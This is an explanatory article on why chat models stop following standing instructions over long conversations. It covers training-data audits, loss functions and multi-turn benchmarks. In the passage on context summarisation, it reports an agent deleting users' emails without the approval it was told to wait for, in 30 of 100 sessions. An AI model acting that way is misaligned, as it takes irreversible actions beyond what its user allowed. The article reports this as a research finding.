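# Single-turn bias in instruction-tuning data and training language models to keep constraints across a conversation

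## Standing and one-off instructions, and how chat models are trained

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-predicting neural network that has been trained further on requests paired with suitable replies, so that it answers as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Each turn of a conversation is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. Some instructions are meant to last for many turns, but the models often stop following them. Claessens (2026), in *Pourquoi ChatGPT finit-il (trop) souvent par faire exactement ce que vous lui*, describes the common complaint that ChatGPT eventually stops following requests to keep it short or never use bullet lists. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, found that models followed constraints less accurately as conversations grew longer, whether the constraints stayed fixed from the start,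 accumulated or replaced one another. Resetting the constraints midway returned accuracy to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before.

One explanation is that a model trained mostly on isolated pairs of one request and one reply may have learned to treat every instruction as applying to only one reply. This is called single-turn bias.

### A conversation with a word limit

For example, a user who is thinking of buying a heat pump writes "From now on, keep answers under 80 words" in turn 1 and asks what a heat pump is. In turn 2 the user asks whether it works in freezing weather. In turn 3 the user asks about running costs and requests that one answer in French, for a relative in Lyon. In turn 4 the user asks about noise. In turn 5 the user drops the word limit and asks for a full account of how the refrigerant circulates, and in turn 6 the user asks what size would suit a small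 house.

A constraint is a requirement on the form, style or content of a reply. The active constraints at a given turn are those in force after all additions, replacements and withdrawals so far. In this conversation, the active constraints change three times.

| Turn | What changes | Active constraints for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sets the word limit | Under 80 words |
| 2 | Nothing | Under 80 words |
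| 3 | The user asks for one answer in French | Under 80 words, in French |
| 4 | The request for French has lapsed | Under 80 words |
| 5 | The user withdraws the word limit | None |
| 6 | Nothing | None |

A 150-word answer in turn 2 or turn 3 breaks a constraint that is still active. The error in turn 3 is easier to miss because the reply correctly uses French. A French answer in turn 4 makes the opposite mistake of following an instruction that no longer applies. So does an answer cut to 60 words in turn 5, which counts as a relapse, meaning that the model obeys a constraint again after the user has withdrawn it.

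*StateWise* (2026), a paper on training models to track changing constraints, represents the state after turn $t$ as a pair $S_t = (A_t, R_t)$, where $A_t$ is the set of active constraints and $R_t$ is the set of constraints that the user has revoked or replaced. Turn 1 of the example is an ADD and turn 5 is a REVOKE. If the user had instead raised the limit to 120 words, that would have been an AMEND. $A_t$ can hold only one constraint of each family, so the old limit would have moved to $R_t$. Two further edits, DISTRACT and RETURN, stand for an unrelated request and the return to the task. None of the five edits covers an instruction that expires by itself, so the French request has to be represented as an ADD in turn 3 and an unspoken REVOKE before turn 4.

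### How long an instruction is meant to last

The word limit in the example is a standing instruction, meant to apply to all later replies until the user changes or withdraws it. The request for French is a one-off instruction, meant for a single reply. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines standing instructions similarly, as ones that stay in effect until the user revises or revokes them or their scope ends. In its example, a user asks the assistant to email Sarah about running late, "but show me the draft before sending anything from now on". The request to see drafts still applies to later emails after this one is sent.

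The same words can appear in a standing or a one-off instruction. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) contrasts "Keep all future answers under 200 words" with "Summarize this article in 200 words". Both set a limit of 200 words, but only the first applies to later replies. The paper's system uses hand-written rules and a small classifier to pick out standing instructions, then supplies them to the model again before each later response. The classifier can return only YES or NO, and under the system's update rule, the list of selected messages only grows. A withdrawal would at best be added to the list beside the limit it cancels, and the model would have to work out which one applies.

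Real users seldom say anything as clear as "all future answers". Someone who opens with "Be brief: what is a heat pump?" has probably asked for one short answer. Someone who writes "be brief" after three long answers is more likely complaining about a habit, and would be annoyed if it returned two questions later. "No bullet points, please" is harder to interpret. It could be a request to redo the last answer as prose or a rule for the whole conversation, and even if it is a rule, it may not apply to a later request for a shopping list. Wang and colleagues included this ambiguity in their test material by opening half of their framings with "For the rest of this session" and leaving the model to infer the duration in the other half.

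A model that writes a long answer two turns after "be brief" may have lost the instruction, or it may have followed a reasonable reading of it. The long answer is a clear failure only if the instruction was worded explicitly, as in the heat pump conversation.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, with the company's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' (OpenAI, 2025). An instruction holds until a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or "otherwise makes it irrelevant", for instance by changing the context of the request. When the assistant can't easily tell a follow-up question from a change of subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, using common-sense cues such as the time between messages.

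Under this rule, the 80-word limit clearly still applies in turns 2, 3 and 4, since nothing in them contradicts it, and the request for French ends with the next question. "Be brief" would probably also persist until the user asks for detail, though this reading stretches the text a little. The tie-break covers cases where it is unclear whether the subject has changed, and someone could accept it and still think "be brief" applied to only one answer.

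That wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the latest version as a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older text and judged the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged", but found several new pages on the use of context, with a warning against overgeneralising from it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), these pages ask the model not to store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and never to let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. The new pages deal largely with memories, files and earlier conversations, so they can be compatible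 with the older wording. If a user said "Be brief" on Monday, the model would keep its answers short for the rest of that conversation, but not in a new one on Friday.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company concedes its models do not yet fully match the document.

### From a conversation to a single sequence

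A language model's input is a list of messages, each with a role (such as user or assistant) and some content. Software turns this list into one long sequence of tokens, the words and word pieces that the model processes, and uses special tokens to mark the boundaries. A word limit has no separate place in this input. *0509 model spec*, an early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, shows a message from the assistant to a programming tool in this format, with markers for where the message begins, who receives it, where its content starts and where the assistant stops.

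Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, write the history before reply $t$ as

$$h_t = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, q_t),$$

where each $q$ is a user message and each $r$ a reply. The model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t)$ to every possible reply, $\theta$ being its adjustable weights. In turn 4 of the heat pump conversation, the sentence about 80 words lies near the beginning of $h_4$, behind three answers and three further questions. If it is to affect the reply, the model has to make use of it from there.

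However good its training data, a model also cannot follow an instruction that is missing from its input. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, OpenAI cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know what was removed. Other systems replace the old messages with a summary. Wang and colleagues tested how this affects an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". Before the conversation was summarised, the agent deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Restating the instruction in the first message after the summary reduced the number from 30 to 13, but a missing instruction cannot explain the violations that remained.

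### What the training methods optimise

Developers start with a model trained to predict text in general, then turn it into an assistant using some mixture of three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example replies token by token. For a training conversation with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

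The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token that came next. The numbers $m_i$ form the loss mask, which determines which tokens count toward the loss. Developers commonly set $m_i$ to 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's, since the aim is to write good replies, not to imitate users. Masked tokens still serve as context for the model but add nothing to the loss.

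The choice of mask matters more in a long conversation than in a single exchange. Suppose the heat pump conversation is a training example and its recorded reply in turn 2 runs to 150 words, breaking the word limit. If the mask counts every reply, the model learns to reproduce that violation as well as any good replies that follow. A mask that counts only the last reply avoids this, but the model then doesn't learn from the replies in turns 1 to 5. The formula also averages over tokens, so a 400-word answer counts roughly five times as much as an 80-word one that follows the limit.

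Preference training works from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same history, one marked better. For turn 4 the better reply might be a 70-word answer about noise and the worse one a 140-word answer with the same facts. An older approach trains a separate reward model to predict such judgements and then tunes the chat model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, reducing

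$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid h)}\right).$$

Here $r^+$ is the better reply, $r^-$ is the worse one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse reply to the better one, relative to the frozen copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to that copy. Unlike SFT data, which contains only good examples, each pair also includes a reply with the mistake.

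In reinforcement learning the model writes replies of its own and receives a score for them. The score can come from a reward model or from a verifier, a program or judge model that decides whether a reply satisfies a constraint; for an 80-word limit, a few lines of code that count words will do. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Li and colleagues write the goal for a whole conversation as maximising

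$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the scores $u_t$ over all $T$ turns. With $T = 1$ this is ordinary single-turn training, and nothing in the score depends on whether the word limit would have survived to turn 2.

The methods also differ in whose replies make up the conversation history. SFT and DPO normally use a fixed history. Reinforcement learning can let the model continue from its own replies, so an overlong answer in turn 2 becomes part of the input for turn 3 and may lead to another. Li and colleagues make the same distinction between static tests, which use a fixed transcript, and interactive tests, in which each reply affects what comes next.

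### The thesis in three links

The case against single-turn data is a chain of three claims:

1. Chat models learn mostly from single-turn examples.
2. Such examples teach a model to treat instructions as one-off.
3. Training on multi-turn conversations with lasting constraints corrects this.

People tend to assert them together, but each needs its own evidence, and any of them could be true while another is false.

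Li and colleagues observe that much of the early work on evaluating and improving language models concentrated on isolated prompts. This makes it plausible that instruction-tuning data are mostly single-turn, but the observation is about the research field, and one has to count the examples in a particular training set to know its make-up.

It is hard to establish what single-turn data teach a model about earlier instructions, because the latest message in each example is the entire history. The rules "follow the latest message" and "follow every instruction in the history" therefore call for the same reply, and the data cannot favour either one. A model might still learn the narrower rule, but something other than the data would have to favour it. Testing whether single-turn training leads to that rule requires an experiment that varies the data and holds everything else constant.

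Observing a finished model is a poor substitute for examining its training data. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the second turn, the model scored 7.81 with the full conversation and 7.80 with only the latest instruction. Han infers that the model treats each instruction independently, but also notes that MT-Bench can be solved from the latest turn alone. If so, even a model that used the history perfectly would have scored about the same with or without it.

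*DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering a model's replies towards a chosen concept, offers the rival explanation that the drift comes from attention, with the model giving an early instruction less weight as the conversation grows. Literal forgetting seems less likely. When Han asked GPT-4o to repeat a particular earlier instruction, 61% of its answers matched the reference perfectly, even though its scores on five of nine multi-turn tasks fell as conversations lengthened.

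Multi-turn data could help even if single-turn data did not cause the problem. Meta's developers reported in 2023 that early versions of Llama 2 lost an initial instruction after a few turns, and they trained against this without needing to establish the cause. An experiment in *DIAL* shows how hard it is to separate the possible explanations. The steering method, trained only on single-turn responses, scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked alone. Putting one to four earlier turns before half the training requests reduced the drift. Those turns were unrelated to the request and carried no lasting constraint, so practice with longer inputs may have been enough to produce the gain. A variant called DIAL-LoRA had the same extra training but still lost the desired concept from turn 2 onwards when the line naming it appeared only in the first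 turn.

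## Counting the single-turn data in a training set

If a developer has published a chat model's training data, anyone can check whether the model learned mostly from single-turn examples. An audit counts the user turns in each conversation, then the tokens after turn 1 that count toward the training loss, and then the later replies that must follow a constraint from an earlier turn. Each count is harder to make than the one before, and almost all published figures are turn counts.

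### User turns per conversation

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) compared two of the largest open SFT sets, Tulu and SmolTalk. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu for its Tulu 3 models, and Hugging Face built SmolTalk for SmolLM2, a small chat model. Of the 911,782 Tulu examples in the comparison, 870,819 (95.5%) were single-turn and 40,963 (4.5%) were multi-turn. Only 30% of SmolTalk was single-turn.

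The Tulu figure is reliable even though the labelling software failed on about 3% of the original 939,344 examples. It may have failed more often on long conversations, but even if every lost example was multi-turn, the multi-turn share would rise only to 7.3%. Most of the multi-turn conversations are short. Those with exactly one follow-up make up 1.8% of the dataset, and each longer length makes up less than 0.8%. Multi-turn conversations make up 23.4% of the editing examples but only 0.5% of the mathematics examples, which account for over a third of the dataset.

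The SmolTalk figure needs correcting. Djuhera and colleagues counted messages, so one request and its reply count as two. By that measure, 39.8% of SmolTalk's examples have six messages and 28% have three, and the multi-turn total includes both groups. But a conversation that starts with the user, alternates between user and assistant, and ends with the assistant has an even number of messages. An example with three messages most likely has a system message (instructions placed before the conversation begins), one request and one reply, which makes it single-turn.

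The sizes of SmolTalk's subsets support this reading. Djuhera and colleagues attribute most of the three-message examples to Magpie-Ultra, a subset of synthetic chats. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), however, Magpie-Ultra conversations have three turns, or six messages. The subset makes up 39.8% of SmolTalk, the same share as the six-message examples, so it cannot account for the three-message ones as well. Five other subsets, which together make up 28.0%, fit better. They cover function calling, summarising, rewriting (two subsets) and obeying system prompts, and in each a system message could hold the task or the list of tools. The match may be partly luck, since some of these subsets could include longer chats. Checking the role labels in the data would settle the question.

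Counted this way, about 58% of SmolTalk is single-turn and 42% is multi-turn. The multi-turn share is still nine times Tulu's, but SmolTalk is no longer mostly multi-turn. The system message in a three-message example may well contain a standing instruction, but the example has only one reply, so it doesn't train a model to keep following the instruction beyond that reply.

Tool use also inflates message counts, because each call and each result adds a message. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's next family of open models, therefore distinguishes "multi-turn" examples, which have several user messages, from "multi-step" ones, which have several tool interactions for one request. Of its 6,600 web-search examples, 76.1% are multi-step, yet every one has a single user message. An auditor should count only user messages that receive a reply.

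The relevant count is of the data as they enter training, after any splitting and repetition. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) expands each dialogue into turn-level training examples, so a five-turn dialogue can become five examples. Other developers repeat some sources several times.

### Other open mixtures and preference data

Dolci Instruct SFT, the set behind the Olmo 3 chat models, has 2,152,112 prompts. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the gap between single-turn and multi-turn ability, calls it "primarily single-turn" but gives no percentage. The breakdown in *Olmo 3* allows a rough estimate. One collection of 200,000 simulated tool-use conversations is 42.3% multi-turn, which is about 85,000 examples, or 4% of the whole set. The other likely sources of multi-turn examples are WildChat, a collection of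 real ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAssistant, whose conversations volunteers wrote, which together supply about 310,000 prompts. In Tulu, the same two sources cannot be more than 40% multi-turn, because Tulu has too few multi-turn examples in total. If that limit also holds in Dolci, the overall multi-turn share is at most about 10%.

Preference data also look mostly single-turn. Dolci Instruct DPO has 259,922 prompts, of which 10,000 come from two purpose-built multi-turn sources. The two conversations in each of those pairs differ only in the last turn, so it is clear which reply the label refers to. For part of this data, the developers used a language model to write follow-up requests. For the rest, they took an existing prompt and added related but independent questions, or paraphrases of the prompt, before it.

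| Training set | Stage | Examples | Multi-turn share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | SFT | 911,782 | 4.5% |
| SmolTalk, counting messages | SFT | 1,024,791 | 70% |
| SmolTalk, system messages set aside | SFT | 1,024,791 | about 42% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 2,152,112 | roughly 4–10% (estimate) |
| Dolci Instruct | DPO | 259,922 | at least 3.8% |

A filter in the Olmo 3 pipeline could remove some of the most useful preference pairs for teaching length limits. To stop the model from learning that longer is better, the developers capped the length difference between the two replies in chat and multi-turn pairs at 100 tokens. The filter would remove a pair with a 70-word answer and a 200-word one, even though that pair would clearly illustrate an 80-word limit.

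FLAN (2021) recast existing language-processing datasets as instructions with one answer each, and Alpaca (2023) paired model-written instructions with one reply each. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, was the well-known multi-turn exception. The older data are still in use, and Tulu and Dolci Instruct SFT each include about 90,000 FLAN examples.

All these figures describe open mixtures. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most of the post-training data behind leading models are not public, so the evidence for a single-turn majority does not extend to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their developers can draw on enormous numbers of real conversations, and their mixtures could be quite different.

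### Tokens after the first turn

The share of conversations with several turns is a poor guide to how much training happens on later replies. A three-turn conversation has two later replies, and the loss mask may include both, one or neither. If $n_{j,t}$ is the number of loss-bearing tokens in reply $t$ of conversation $j$, the quantity to compute is

$$\text{later-turn share} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t \geq 2} n_{j,t}}{\sum_j \sum_{t \geq 1} n_{j,t}}.$$

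Suppose all replies in SmolTalk are equally long. Every 100 conversations then include 100 first replies and, from Magpie-Ultra alone, about 80 later ones. If the loss mask includes every reply, at least 44% of the tokens that count toward the loss come after turn 1. If it includes only the last reply of each conversation, about 42% do. The percentages are similar, but the two masks train on different replies, since the last-reply mask skips the middle turn of every Magpie-Ultra conversation.

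Real replies vary in length. WildChat is one of the two Tulu subsets with the longest examples, so the later-turn share of tokens could well be higher than 4.5%. A short script that applies the chat format and the mask will give the exact share.

Truncation has the opposite effect. *SmolLM2* used sequences of up to 8,192 tokens for SFT but only 1,024 for DPO, which leaves room for perhaps three or four exchanges of moderate length. The paper reports that the short sequences did not harm the model's ability to handle 8,000 tokens of context, but a preference example cut to 1,024 tokens cannot contain a constraint set ten turns earlier.

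The way a trainer averages the loss also affects how to interpret the count. Djuhera and colleagues summed the losses of individual tokens, which weights every token equally, so the share of tokens in later turns is also those turns' share of the training weight. The more common practice of averaging within each batch gives a token more weight when its batch contains few others. The difference is probably small for a well-shuffled dataset, but a careful audit would weight tokens as the trainer does.

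### Later replies that an earlier constraint governs

Many multi-turn conversations don't train a model to remember earlier messages. A user might ask about heat pumps, then about train times, then for a birthday poem, and a model could handle each request well using only the latest message.

A deletion test can show whether a later reply in a conversation depends on the earlier turns. The auditor removes those turns and asks a person or a model whether the reply would still be a correct answer to the message that remains. If it would, the reply did not depend on the history.

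Han's MT-Bench experiment in effect applied the deletion test to a whole benchmark, using new replies instead of recorded ones. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 7.94 over the two turns with or without the earlier instructions. Every MT-Bench conversation is multi-turn, so a training set built on the same pattern would count as 100% multi-turn while rarely, if ever, requiring the model to look back at earlier turns. Han similarly criticizes MT-Eval, another multi-turn benchmark, because in three of its four tasks the new instruction either stands alone or concerns only the previous reply.

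For standing instructions, the simple version of the test produces both false positives and false negatives. In turn 2 of the heat pump conversation, the user asks whether "it" works in freezing weather. Without turn 1, the judge can't tell what "it" is and may reject the reply for a reason unrelated to the word limit. In turn 4, the user asks about noise. A 70-word answer looks good to a judge who hasn't seen the limit, so the test would find no effect of the history, even though the limit would have made a 150-word answer wrong.

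Both problems go away if the auditor deletes only the constraint and looks at the replies that a model would then write:

1. Choose a constraint that is active at the target reply and delete the words that set it, leaving the rest of the history in place.
2. Have a model write several replies to this shortened history.
3. Use a verifier to find the share of these replies that break the deleted constraint.
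4. Check the recorded reply against the same constraint.

In symbols, if $h_t^{-c}$ is the history without constraint $c$, the third step estimates

$$b = \Pr_{r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t^{-c})}\left[\,r \text{ breaks } c\,\right].$$

When $b$ is high and the recorded reply satisfies the constraint, the example trains a model to use the earlier instruction. When $b$ is near zero, as it would be for "don't swear", the model would have complied anyway and learns little from the example. Replies that break an active constraint need a separate count, because supervised training on them makes the violation more likely. The test also works for withdrawals. If the withdrawal in turn 5 is deleted, the old 80-word limit still applies in turn 6 and a recorded 150-word answer would break it, so the example trains the model to stop following a withdrawn instruction.

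A random sample is enough to estimate the share of later replies that have a binding constraint. If the share is a tenth, a sample of 400 replies will estimate it to within about three percentage points. The judge's mistakes matter more when binding constraints are rare. If only 2% of later replies have one and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest, then out of 1,000 replies it would flag at most 20 correctly and about 49 by mistake. Someone should therefore read the flagged examples before reporting a total.

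Public figures of this kind are scarce. Han quotes a 2025 survey which found that nobody had systematically analysed publicly available data for multi-turn instruction following. The following calculation is therefore illustrative. If 4.5% of a dataset of 100,000 conversations are multi-turn, the share measured in Tulu, then 4,500 are multi-turn. If a tenth of those carry a binding constraint from an earlier turn, 450 examples, or 0.45% of the dataset, train the model to keep constraints across turns. The tenth is an invented figure. The total would be 45 if the share were 1%, and 2,250 if it were half.

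Most of the other 99,550 examples fit "follow the latest message" and "follow every active instruction" equally well, so the 450 may be the only examples that favour the broader rule. Experiments would have to show whether 450 are enough, but small amounts of data can matter. In training runs by Graf and colleagues, adding 10,000 conversations was enough to raise Olmo 3's multi-turn scores.

Developers also train deliberately on constraints, but usually on constraints in the message that the model is answering, which is another reason to suspect an imbalance. SmolTalk includes 36,000 instructions with detailed constraints, each paired with one response, and Tulu has a category of about 30,000 examples for precise instruction following. If a tenth of Tulu's multi-turn examples carried a binding earlier constraint (the same invented figure as before), there would be about 4,100 of them, or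 roughly one for every seven in that category. Most constraints in such a mixture would be in the latest message. The data would still be consistent with both rules, but a model trained on it could very reliably find constraints by looking only at the latest message.

### Why most examples stop after one reply

Single-turn examples are cheaper. Li, Zhang and Ye note that these examples are easy to synthesise and that a developer can score each one in isolation, whereas Graf and colleagues describe collecting real interactions by hand on a large scale as expensive.

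Multi-turn data also tend to score worse on the usual measures of quality. Li, Zhang and Ye had GPT-4o rate 1,000 examples from Alpaca and 1,000 from a corpus of bank customer-service dialogues for helpfulness, relevance and clarity, and the banking replies scored lower on all three. In the dialogues, they found later turns that drifted from the user's original intent, long stretches of small talk at the end, and replies that ignored the requested format. The two datasets also differ in subject and origin, so the comparison can't show that extra turns lower quality. Tulu offers a somewhat closer comparison because its single-turn and multi-turn examples come from the same mixture. The labelling model rated the user's side of the exchange as poor or very poor in 26.5% of multi-turn examples and 10.4% of single-turn ones. A developer who filters for quality will therefore tend to discard multi-turn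 conversations first.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters at least as much. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes adding and removing datasets to improve whichever skills lagged. That procedure favours multi-turn data only if the data raise the score on some test. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on each of the two full datasets and measured it on IFEval, which tests constraints stated in a single request. The model scored 74.09 after Tulu and 74.51 after SmolTalk, although the share of multi-turn examples differs ninefold between the two datasets. A developer relying on that score would have no reason to pay for multi-turn data. The SmolLM2 team did use MT-Bench to compare candidate datasets, but GPT-3.5-turbo can handle that test from the latest message alone, so it gives little reason to prefer conversations with lasting constraints.

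Simulating users is the remaining obstacle. A convincing simulated user has to keep track of the conversation and stick to a goal, and Graf and colleagues list both among the known difficulties. Producing extra turns is not hard. *Olmo 3* reports that conversations with several user messages were easier to synthesise than requests that need several tool interactions, and Magpie-Ultra began as a million three-turn conversations written by a single large model. The convenient shortcut is to write the user's messages independently of one another, as *Olmo 3* does by putting related questions or paraphrases before the final prompt. This avoids simulating a user, but the final request then makes sense on its own, so the reply to it will normally pass the deletion test even when all the earlier turns are removed.

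## Measuring lost constraints and separating the possible causes

When a user complains that a model forgets instructions, the model may be breaking a word limit once in twenty replies, keeping it for ten turns and then abandoning it for good, or never meeting it at all. Each of these would need a different explanation, so researchers need to choose how to measure the failure before they argue about training data.

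### Per-turn accuracy and whole-conversation success

Per-turn accuracy is the share of conversations in which the reply at a given turn satisfies every active constraint. Its average over all turns after the first is later-turn compliance. Whole-conversation success is the share of conversations in which every reply complies. If $s_t$ is 1 when reply $t$ satisfies every active constraint and 0 otherwise, then over $T$ turns

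$$a_t = \Pr(s_t = 1), \qquad C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} a_t, \qquad W = \Pr(s_1 = s_2 = \dots = s_T = 1).$$

If accuracy is the same $a$ at every turn and the turns are independent, then $W = a^T$. At 95% accuracy per turn, every reply succeeds in about 60% of 10-turn conversations ($0.95^{10}$) and 8% of 50-turn conversations.

Without independence, per-turn accuracy only sets limits on whole-conversation success:

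$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - T(1-a)\bigr) \le W \le a.$$

If a model keeps a constraint on 95% of turns in ten-turn conversations, $W$, the share of conversations with no lapse, can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all the lapses fall in one conversation in twenty, which fails at every turn, and 50% if no conversation has more than one lapse. An evaluator should therefore report both the per-turn rate and $W$.

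In practice, lapses tend to cluster. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps changing topics and constraints, and gives up after three failed replies in a row. GPT-5 satisfied every constraint in 72.9% of its replies, but in only 29.1% of those that came immediately after a failure. The stopping rule explains part of this gap, because every conversation has to end in three failures. But if turns were independent and GPT-5 had the same overall pass rate, the second figure would still be roughly 60%, and conversations would last 68 turns on average instead of the observed 19.3.

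Lapses could cluster because some conversations are harder throughout or get harder as constraints accumulate, or because one lapse makes the next more likely. The pass rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

A model can also break a constraint that it has not lost. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a conversation in which the user asks, in turn 3, that the last word of each sentence become the first word of the next. In turn 4, Claude Opus 4.6 did this correctly at the first and third transitions between sentences, but at the second it followed "sea" with "Sea-light". The model was clearly still using the rule, but got one word wrong.

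Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model for obeying an instruction that made no difference. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested 28 instructions from the VerIFY benchmark and included a condition without the instruction. Gemma2 27B still "complied" 35% of the time, mainly because few answers would contain a forbidden word such as "bomb" anyway. For style instructions, such as starting every reply with "Indeed", the figure was 2% to 3%. Averaging scores for forbidden-word and style instructions can therefore hide a nearly total loss of compliance with the style instructions.

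### Who writes the history and who checks the reply

Testing each model on a conversation built from its own earlier replies is close to real use, but each model ends up in a different conversation. If a model breaks a word limit by writing 150 words in turn 2 and 160 in turn 3, the second lapse may be due to the age of the instruction or to the example set by the first lapse. A fixed history gives every model the same earlier replies, and the experimenter can edit one of them without changing anything else. But those replies may be better or worse than the tested model's own, and a model can appear to follow the constraint merely by copying earlier replies that do.

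A program is the best way to check anything that code can count. It gives the same result every time unless its code changes. After Xu and colleagues updated their checkers, the reference replies for three tasks no longer passed. Checking tone, persona and audience requires a judge model, and these models make mistakes.

*SEQUOR* used GPT-oss-120B as its judge and tested it on answers that other models had written either to satisfy a constraint or to break it. The judge accepted 88.3% of the compliant answers and rejected 98.8% of the violations. People checked only a subset of the answers, so some of the rejected "compliant" ones may have been faulty. But if the errors are the judge's and are independent, a perfect model would score 88% with one constraint and 69% with three, and would appear to get through only 29% of ten-turn conversations without a violation. The judge receives only the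 reply and one constraint, so the length of the conversation can't affect it directly, and its errors would make a decline over time look slightly smaller. But they could account for much of an apparent drop in scores when constraints are added.

Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same replies. The choice of judge changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 the strictest, but it barely changed the ranking of models. On individual items, two judges agreed 93% to 95% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 85% agreement because most items pass. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Comparing two conditions under one judge is therefore fairly safe, but an absolute score means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

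### A decline over 50 turns and none between four and ten

*SEQUOR* (May 2026) combines 1,446 constraints extracted from real chats with 200 scripts of 50 questions each. It excludes constraints that models follow by default and those on which judges disagree. The instructions explicitly cover the whole conversation ("In all your responses, make sure to adhere to this rule"). Eleven models answered the questions, each continuing from its own replies. The drops below are in percentage points, from turn 1 to turn 50.

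| Regime | How constraints enter | Average drop | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One at turn 1 | 26 | 4.5 to 54.5 |
| Tuples | Three at turn 1 | 38 | 16.5 to 62 |
| Add | One at turn 1, two more at intervals of 5 or 10 turns | 63 | 40 to 93.5 (10-turn interval) |
| Replace | One at a time, replaced every 5 or 10 turns | 23 (10-turn interval) | 7.5 to 45.5 |
| Everything | Up to three at random intervals, added or replaced | 27 | 9 to 48 |

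The 63-point drop overstates the loss of early instructions, because it compares a reply under one constraint with a reply under three. Missing text may also contribute, because the software cut off the oldest part of a conversation when it exceeded the model's input limit, and GPT-oss-120B's Single conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, with wide variation. But missing text can't explain the whole decline, since accuracy still fell by 27 points in the Everything regime, where the active constraints were always within the last 15 turns.

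In ComplexIF, which came out later in 2026, Xu and colleagues instead found no detectable effect of conversation length, and models broke constraints from the opening turn no more often than those from recent turns. The benchmark's verifiable split has 1,245 conversations of four to ten turns, each with one to three format constraints that a program can check. The earlier assistant replies are fixed, and only the last reply is scored. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

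The estimated slope was +0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46. Between four and ten turns, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9, which rules out a steep decline but not a gentle one. If we assume that accuracy in *SEQUOR*'s Single regime started at 85%, a 26-point drop would be a loss of three-tenths over 49 turns. The same proportional rate would lower ComplexIF's already low pass rates by only about 1 point in six turns, a decline that could easily go undetected.

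### Length, history and number of constraints

The number of constraints alone can't explain why the two results differ. *SEQUOR* shows a decline even with one constraint, while ComplexIF's slope stays near zero whether a task has one, two or three.

Length clearly explains part of the difference, since ComplexIF's ten turns are a fifth of a *SEQUOR* conversation. Shorter tests don't help explain the rest, because Multi-IF stops at three turns and SysBench tests instructions in a system message. But the results in *SEQUOR*'s Replace regime are hard to explain by length alone. Accuracy recovered even after the replacement at turn 41, so 40 earlier turns didn't prevent the models from following a new instruction. Nine turns later, accuracy was 23 points below its first-turn level, whereas a 26-point drop took 49 turns in the Single regime.

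Replace and Single conversations differ in their history. At turn 42 of a Replace conversation, the history contains about one reply that follows the current constraint and 40 that the model wrote under other constraints. At turn 2 of a Single conversation, it contains no replies written under other constraints. If models copy the form of their earlier answers, compliance should fall faster after a late replacement, as it does.

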